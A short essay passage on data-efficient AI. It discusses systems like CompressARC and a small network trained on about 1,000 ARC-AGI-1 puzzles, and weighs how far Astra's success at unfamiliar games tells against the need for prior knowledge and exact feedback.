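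Some researchers are trying to build systems that need much less data. CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. According to ARC Prize, it solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about 1,000 puzzles. These results are impressive for so little data, but neither system can do anything except ARC puzzles. Nobody has yet built a system that is as broad as a language model but trained on as little text as a person reads.

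Data efficiency matters little to a company that needs a contract translated, but much more where there is little data to learn from, as with a disease that appeared last month or a one-of-a-kind factory machine. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* described models as able to automate a field only if they already knew enough about it and could get exact feedback on their answers. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is good evidence against the need for prior knowledge. It is weaker evidence against the need for exact feedback, because a player always finds out whether it has finished a level, while a doctor treating a new disease may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked.
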